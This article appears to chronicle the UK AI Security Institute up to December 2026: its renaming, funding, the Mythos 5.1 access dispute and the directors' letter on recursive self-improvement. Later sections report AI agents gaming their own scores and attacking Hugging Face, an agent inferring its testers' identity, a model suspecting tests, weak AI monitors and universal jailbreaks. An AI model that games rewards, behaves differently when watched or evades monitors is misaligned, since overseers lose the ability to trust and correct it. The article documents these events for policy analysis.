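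The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November Ilott and Leung welcomed its plan to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to the institute's power and independence. By mid-January 2025 the rules had not reached Parliament. MLex reported that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still calling for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly kept a new model from the government institute's testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

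## From safety to security: the institute from February 2025 to December 2026

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study crime and security problems. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

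The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other DSIT programmes. DSIT had listed biased outputs in the overview paper as a likely subject of early tests. The career advice test shown at Bletchley Park measured this kind of bias and would have been a low priority under the new policy.

Loss of control remained within the institute's remit. Kyle cited Bengio's report and wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control is a safety problem rather than a security one under the overview paper's definitions, so the institute kept much of its safety work despite replacing "safety" with "security" in its name.

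### The dispute over scope

The case against the narrower scope is that it drops harms people already suffer. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harms, such as damage to mental health. The institute also had early access to unreleased models, which DSIT's other programmes lacked. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but that scheme supports the development of remedies for bias and does not replace a state tester that can measure bias in a new model before the public uses it.

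Kyle defended the change by arguing that the model abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he gave no evidence for this in the letter. The overview paper contains a stronger argument for his position. In it, DSIT said the institute should take on only work that universities and companies could not or did not do. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon takes secret knowledge, so academics cannot easily do it, although they can test a public chatbot for bias.

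The institute's later work supports each side in part. The critics' complaint about bias holds, but the institute did not give up societal research altogether. The AI Security Institute features a study of how conversational AI persuades people, based on large-scale experiments and published in *Science*. It also studied how people use AI agents, with evidence from 177,000 agent tools. Manipulation was on DSIT's 2023 list of societal harms, and how people use AI was one of the institute's two societal questions in 2024, so research on both topics continued after the renaming. But neither study is about bias, and persuasion also matters to security because a hostile state could use it for disinformation. The institute now names cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as its main concerns.

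The mission statement changed too, though neither version contains the word "security". The old mission, which appears in both the overview paper and the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page, was to minimise surprise. The AI Security Institute now aims to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". A dangerous advance that nobody foresaw would have counted as a failure under the old mission, but ministers could still be surprised even if the institute fulfilled the new one. The new statement also commits the institute to developing and testing ways to reduce the risks, whereas in 2023 DSIT presented new approaches to safety only as one strand of research that the institute might pursue.

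### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, most of DSIT's science and innovation work went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over Burnham's changes to technology policy.

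The move partly undid the separation of 2023, when the institute took over the Taskforce's safety work and DSIT's policy teams kept the Taskforce's work on public-sector AI. Both now belong to the Cabinet Office, which puts the institute closer to the Prime Minister and to the officials whose job is to get the state using AI. Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce close to his office. Its aims include growth and public-sector transformation, much like the aims ministers gave the first Taskforce in April 2023.

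Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In July, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

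It is hard to tell whether the government has kept the overview paper's pledge to maintain funding for the rest of the decade. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, announced £500 million of new money from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Officials did not give the institute's share, and neither this announcement nor the July fact sheet includes a headcount.

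Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing leading technical staff into government for less than companies would pay them.

### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first of its kind, brings together test results on cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and autonomy. Computer Weekly reported that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from under 10%. Safeguards also improved. Testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in earlier models but several hours in a later generation, roughly 40 times as long, according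 to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

That is progress since May 2024, when fairly basic attacks worked on all four of the models tested. But the testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. The 40-fold figure measures only the effort needed to find a jailbreak, and once somebody has found one, others may be able to copy it in minutes.

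Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model controls access to it. In a newer test, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a pre-release test shows that a closed model has a dangerous cyber ability, governments may have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model.

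In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. Although staff had taken steps to hide where the agent was, it worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can tell who is testing it could behave differently during the test.

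### The access dispute of 2026

The institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic did not give the institute a later model, Mythos 5.1. After the Financial Times reported this in September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

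Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan adds that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The company had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

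On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters repeated the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, but representatives for Trump and the two companies had not yet commented. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. He did not name the models, so his statement does not show whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

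Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the institute waited longer than 17 days for that model.

In 2024 MPs had worried that companies might refuse to cooperate. This time the White House had intervened, and a developer that wanted to help the British testers would have had to disregard its request. The institute's access to American models now depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

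### The argument over legal powers

Supporters of legislation want to end this dependence. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become a statutory regulator that licenses the developers of the most powerful models. Companies would have to meet safety requirements before, during and after development, and the regulator would ban abilities such as unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement. This goes far beyond a right to test models. A narrower law could require only that developers provide models before releasing them in the UK.

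Events in the autumn added to the pressure. Breese cites reports that AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. Breese also cites the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that AI companies had failed to act responsibly.

Narayan resisted, telling Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK already had an effective ban on building superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a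 ban. Narayan's argument also does not address the institute's problem, because the models the institute most needs to test come from the US.

Other objections to a legal power are stronger. Companies now give the institute's staff technical help and information that a statute might not cover, and they might offer less if a regulator could use the results against them. A British law alone would not have settled the September dispute, because Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a request from its own. Ministers could have barred an untested model from the British market, but British users, including those who defend computer networks, would then have lost access to it.

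These objections weaken the case for relying on a legal power alone, but they do not show that the voluntary system is adequate, because it failed in September without any company breaking a rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access. For example, it could help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and it could study ways to verify developers' claims about their systems. This would make the institute useful even when a company withheld a model, though it would not tell the government what that model could do.

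Narayan's tone had changed by October, when he said in the Cabinet Office announcement, "We will legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. The government was also considering how organisations could report near misses. On 30 November Burnham set out his plans. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but the announcement contained no power to make them accept evaluation.

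### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help to build their successors. Full automation of that work is called recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read this conclusion to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

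Press coverage made the directors' letter sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words. The directors had written that it was highly uncertain how far the automation would go. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after they wrote the letter, also gave reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

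Much of the evidence came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, lists the main figures:

- OpenAI's researchers each directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February.
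- The evaluation group METR, using internal data, put the resulting speed-up in model improvement at about a factor of two.

According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute itself had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Task length almost triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

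Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raised doubts about using AI models to supervise large numbers of AI agents. When Astra checked another model's work, it missed known violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. These figures are shares of the violations according to ai-monitor, but shares of the transcripts Astra reviewed according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. On either reading, Astra did worse with the extra information. People cannot easily take over the job. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents work at once on an internal platform at Anthropic, and that staff read only about 50 of some 100,000 transcripts that an automated monitor flags.

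The letter comes close to the early warning that DSIT promised in 2023. State scientists saw a trend, judged it dangerous and told the Prime Minister, who had the letter published within a day. But some of the harm had already happened. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated to manipulate their own scores, and around 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

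The letter also warns that Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In 2023 DSIT had mainly worried that testers would fail to bring out everything a model could do. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, or never release them, so a test shortly before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use.

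Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and he told MPs that his response also drew on those conversations. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which could let them see models before release. The UK will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute's first task under the plan is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
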